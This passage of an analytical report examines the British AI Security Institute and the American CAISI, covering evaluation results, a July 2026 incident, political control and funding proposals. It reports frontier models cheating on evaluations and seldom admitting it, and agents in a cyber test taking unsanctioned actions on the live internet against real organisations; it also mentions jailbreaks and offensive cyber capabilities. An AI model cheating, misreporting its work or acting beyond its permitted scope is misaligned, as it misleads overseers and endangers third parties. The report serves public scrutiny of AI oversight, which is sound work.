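Cheating pushes the scores in the other direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July, defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or breaking its rules to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution. All five models the institute checked tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it helped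 little, because they often failed to mention the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning wasn't conclusive either, and the institute lacked full access to that reasoning for two OpenAI models.

Staff read the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes, and they know of no published score that a model achieved by cheating. However, they can rule out only the kinds of cheating they are able to detect. The institute expects detection to become harder as models improve, and companies' shorter release cycles will leave less time to read transcripts.

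Both findings lower confidence in particular numbers, but they are also a reason to trust the institute more, because it found, measured and published the faults itself. It did so even though one of them weakened a figure ministers had already used. A company's own testers may be just as careful, but they have less reason to tell the public that earlier safety scores were too low.

### The July incident

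On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

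The containment was weak. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so activity that began on 25 July went unnoticed for three days. Staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It also had a recent warning in its own report on cheating, published a week before the alert, which described a misconfigured test in which a model had reached an outside service and triggered a security alarm. Misconfigured tasks contributed to the July incident too.

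The institute's response afterwards was more impressive. It went public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, with a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. The institute named its own design choices as a cause and said that human vigilance, more than any technical barrier, had prevented a worse outcome. Keeping quiet would have been difficult because it had to notify the outsiders affected, but it didn't have to publish so much unflattering detail.

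AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended, and said METR would carry out an independent review. On 1 October it published a security update covering recent changes and "the work that remains". An analysis of the models' behaviour followed on 23 October. By then AISI had also reported on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, so the incident hadn't stopped its testing. Companies that lend the institute models with the filters off now have a good reason to ask how it contains them.

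### Being cited and changing a decision

Two days after the institute's Mythos test appeared, the technology secretary and the security minister cited it in an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. It added that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, where the institute's estimate had been eight. The institute did not publish its own account of the faster rate until May, and it gave the figure as 4.7 months. The ministers had either rounded the figure down, which made progress look faster, or seen a newer one.

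The ministers then asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under an existing government scheme and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They acknowledged that these were the same steps the government recommended against ordinary hackers. The test had made the advice more urgent, but keeping it the same may well be right, since Mythos compromised the simulated network partly because nobody was defending it.

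The communications regulator Ofcom went a little further on 21 April. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, cited the evaluation and told operators of essential services that Ofcom regulates to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them, in line with their existing legal duties. Ofcom said it would contact them to check on progress. Black described Mythos as "incrementally" more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the ministers' "substantially". The institute had reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag exercises and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, so its findings could support either description.

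The institute's influence is easier to trace in finance. The Bank of England judged in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that rapid progress in frontier AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) said the institute's tests were part of that report's evidence. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, cited the institute's GPT-5.5 evaluation in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee and repeated its warning that success in a simulation doesn't prove success against well-defended targets. The institute had also met banks and officials in May to discuss how the sector should respond.

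The Bank now expects its stress tests to put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once, and it is considering whether to expect firms to have stronger recovery systems. The institute's work probably contributed to these changes in the Bank's plans, but it's hard to say how much. Bailey said the Bank's focus on the subject began with the release of Mythos, and he listed several sources for its assessment, including its own supervision of firms. The Bank had already told the committee on 1 April, before the Mythos test, that it was working AI scenarios into its exercises.

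Other official documents don't mention the institute. In May, the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement with the Bank and the Treasury that listed practical steps against AI-driven attacks. They referred firms to the NCSC for guidance and said they were introducing no new expectations. Only Anthropic had the full list of weaknesses Mythos had found, and CMS reported that Bailey asked the company to describe them to members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

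The institute says it works with the NCSC, which publishes advice for businesses, and the two have written jointly on using AI for defence. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive published a warning in the Financial Times at the same time as the ministers' letter. None of this shows that the institute's tests changed any NCSC advice.

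The Mythos result did not immediately move the government towards compulsory testing. On 28 April an MP's question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities received a reply from Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Narayan repeated the government's preference for regulation at the point of use and said that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used its early access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister would have made a stronger case by naming a specific risk that somebody then removed.

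Companies are the most likely to have changed something in response to the institute's testing, since they work with it on fixes. The New York Times reported that in spring 2026 the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI presumably fixed that weakness. But no company is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's results. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when the institute published its findings, and we don't know publicly whether the institute's private findings influenced that decision.

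Foreign governments have copied the British institute more visibly than they have acted on its findings. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. The New York Times reported that by mid-2026 the Trump administration was considering AI vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach.

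## What have renaming and political control done to the American centre's standing?

The United States had its own testing body long before the Trump administration considered British-style vetting. The American centre is widely thought to employ some of the best technical staff in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once sat on the British advisory board. But between April and July 2026 the centre lost two directors, and the White House tightened its control over it.

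### Changes of name and changes of function

The centre is a research unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and reports to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Its recruiters call it "a startup within government", which is almost the same phrase Hogarth used for the Taskforce. Like the British institute, it cannot order a company to do anything.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. According to slides by NIST (2025), the centre would stay inside NIST and be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation, as part of a wider loosening of federal oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming more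 than cosmetic.

That describes the mission fairly, but much of the work continued. Under its old name, the centre set up a taskforce of experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies and the NSA to study national security risks. The taskforce kept growing after the change, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Two people familiar with the centre said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The clearest addition to its work was competition with China. Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks, including national security evaluations and analysis of how other countries' AI compares.

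The change of name to CAISSI in autumn 2026 is even weaker evidence about the centre. Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in the same words as in 2025, except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems".

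Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, four months before the Americans dropped "Safety" from theirs. The British institute, AISI, continued its research on AI escaping human control. It set out its approach to the problem that March and reported tests of Anthropic's models for misalignment in November. By February 2026 it and its partners had assembled £27 million for alignment research. Crime became more prominent in its publications, with work on fraud and AI-generated child abuse imagery, but it also kept studying chatbot flattery and political persuasion, which hardly fit a narrow idea of security.

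The two bodies differ much more in funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put the centre's funding this year at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year government loan. It estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

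### Directors, orders and the June halt

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, relays The Washington Post's account that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This explanation for Burns's removal rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, he lost the job because he had the experience that Hogarth most wanted in a recruit.

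His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, while Fall was director, the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities. CISA was a surprising choice because the administration had cut its staff by a third, as the Brennan Center pointed out. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

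A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The centre would continue testing internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The directive reportedly came amid growing fear that advanced models could help people launch cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep test questions and methods secret, but a weaker one to withhold conclusions, since the British institute had published its findings on Mythos without giving attackers much help.

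Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), addressed to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the centre's reports on Chinese models and asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". More questions from Congress followed in August.

Fall resigned in July after about three months, and no reason was made public. Arvind Raman, who had taken over as director of NIST on 30 June, also became the centre's acting director. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the post was still vacant in early November.

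In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre six months earlier. In a story ABC News published on 8 November, two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. Formally, the centre still answers to NIST's director.

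### What the centre still publishes

The June halt was only partial. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, according to NIST (2026), and a joint assessment of another, Kimi K3, six days later. The directive's text isn't public, so it may have covered only American models, or officials may have approved these two reports individually. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing altogether.

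The halt also deprived the public of less information than some critics assumed, because only a handful of the centre's reports on individual models are public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an anonymous tracker of government actions, described a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", but that figure matches the number of tests the centre had completed by May, not the number it had published. Apart from the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the best-known reports all concern Chinese models, including two on DeepSeek's.

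One likely reason is that the Chinese models in these reports are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so the centre doesn't risk losing access by criticising them. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but behind the leading American ones. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, although users who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway. Reports like these help companies decide whether to use a Chinese model, but give Congress much less information about the models Americans use most.

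Kimi K3 was the most urgent case because its maker, Moonshot AI, released it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before that deadline. On "The Last Ones", the simulated network from the Mythos test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had succeeded six and seven times.

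The testers also asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never got the target to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did this for 20 of the flaws on average, a gap much too large to be chance. Kimi K3's overall cyber ranking is less certain because it rests on this one benchmark, while the other models' rankings draw on a wider range of tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of its attempts.

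Earlier tests make the result less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6, second only to Mythos in April, had averaged 16 steps on the same network. If the conditions were comparable, a model that anyone would soon be able to download matched Opus 4.6 about three months later. AISI separately found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

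Lutnick publicised the favourable half of the result, posting that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", according to Damus (2026). This was accurate, but the testers had also found that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access. The administration was then considering a ban on Chinese open models, and it's not clear whether the assessment influenced that debate.

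The centre's work also reaches the public through partners. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built under a research agreement from February 2025 that has outlasted both renamings. The answers to its 600 questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as instructions for a synthesis that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

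Scale presents DualChem as a way to measure how much a model helps a novice. But a model's accuracy on DualChem can't show that without a comparison group like the one in the British virology study, because a novice might find the same answers online. DualChem does give the government questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training, and Scale said the government chose chemistry as the subject.

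### Whom did officials listen to?

The best test of the centre's standing came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an unexplained export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. The department lifted the restriction later that month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to Сизов.

The centre belongs to the department that issued the directive, and it seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former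 AI czar David Sacks. The centre had just as little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

These accounts mention no official who cited the centre's results as a reason for imposing or lifting the directive, whereas British ministers had publicly cited their institute's Mythos test. However, the accounts come largely from unnamed sources, and a test result may have mattered more than those sources knew.

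Transformer also pointed out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the centre. But companies choose what to include, as OpenAI did with its o1 report, so the centre may have found weaknesses in these newer models that nobody has published.

The centre's future role is equally unclear. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities, but did not name the centre among the participating agencies. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Transformer had reported that the centre would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards then under discussion, and Reuters said in October that it had a role in the administration's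 testing framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the centre can do more than test models and pass on the results. Later in September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check that they do it.

### Is the White House a threat or an opportunity?

Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cyber-security and biological weapons, and that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

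The June directive gives the hopeful view some support. Presidential advisers decided what happened to Mythos, and the centre's results might have counted for more if its leaders had worked beside those advisers. But the White House removed Burns, and the transferred officials would report to Cairncross, who helped stop the centre's reports. The promised prominence and the money are both still hypothetical.

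Political pressure could make the centre too harsh on a company as well as too lenient towards industry. An administration in dispute with Anthropic could want harsh findings about that company as easily as gentle ones about its competitors. Nobody outside the government can check for either kind of bias while the results stay secret. Publishing at least the main conclusions on American models would answer the critics better than changing who the centre reports to.

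### Proposals for a stronger tester

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

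A law would make the centre harder to abolish and its jobs easier to fill, but would not by itself make the president's advisers use its results. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed placing it in another department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth can conflict with testing for danger.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a flaw in the June executive order. The NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get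 early access to frontier models. The research centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

AI companies have made proposals too. In early June, OpenAI called for more money and support for the centre. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an independent standards body for the industry, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. FINRA is funded by the firms it supervises. A standards body funded this way would have a more reliable income than the centre but would need strong safeguards against its members' influence.

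The most detailed plan came from Anthropic (2026), whose June framework would require large developers to use independent evaluators. The evaluators would see the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and publish their own reviews. Ideally, a government agency would become able to do this work itself, and it might eventually replace the private evaluators. The framework also offers options for blocking dangerous models, including fines and bans on further releases. To limit abuse, the agency might have to go to court or act only on listed violations, and it could not treat a developer differently for reasons unrelated to the developer's models.

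Since June, companies have had an obvious reason to ask for a stronger tester, because a technical agency with published criteria would be easier to plan around than an unexplained directive. This can't explain OpenAI's request, which came before the directive. But a careful company also loses less business to its competitors if they all have to pass the same tests, and customers may trust a government's findings more than a developer's own.

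Some companies may also hope that a federal tester will replace state regulation. Obernolte's broader draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Anthropic opposes such a trade unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework.

A company gives up very little by supporting a bigger budget for an adviser without powers. It would give up more under Anthropic's framework, because evaluators would have a legal claim to information that companies now share voluntarily.
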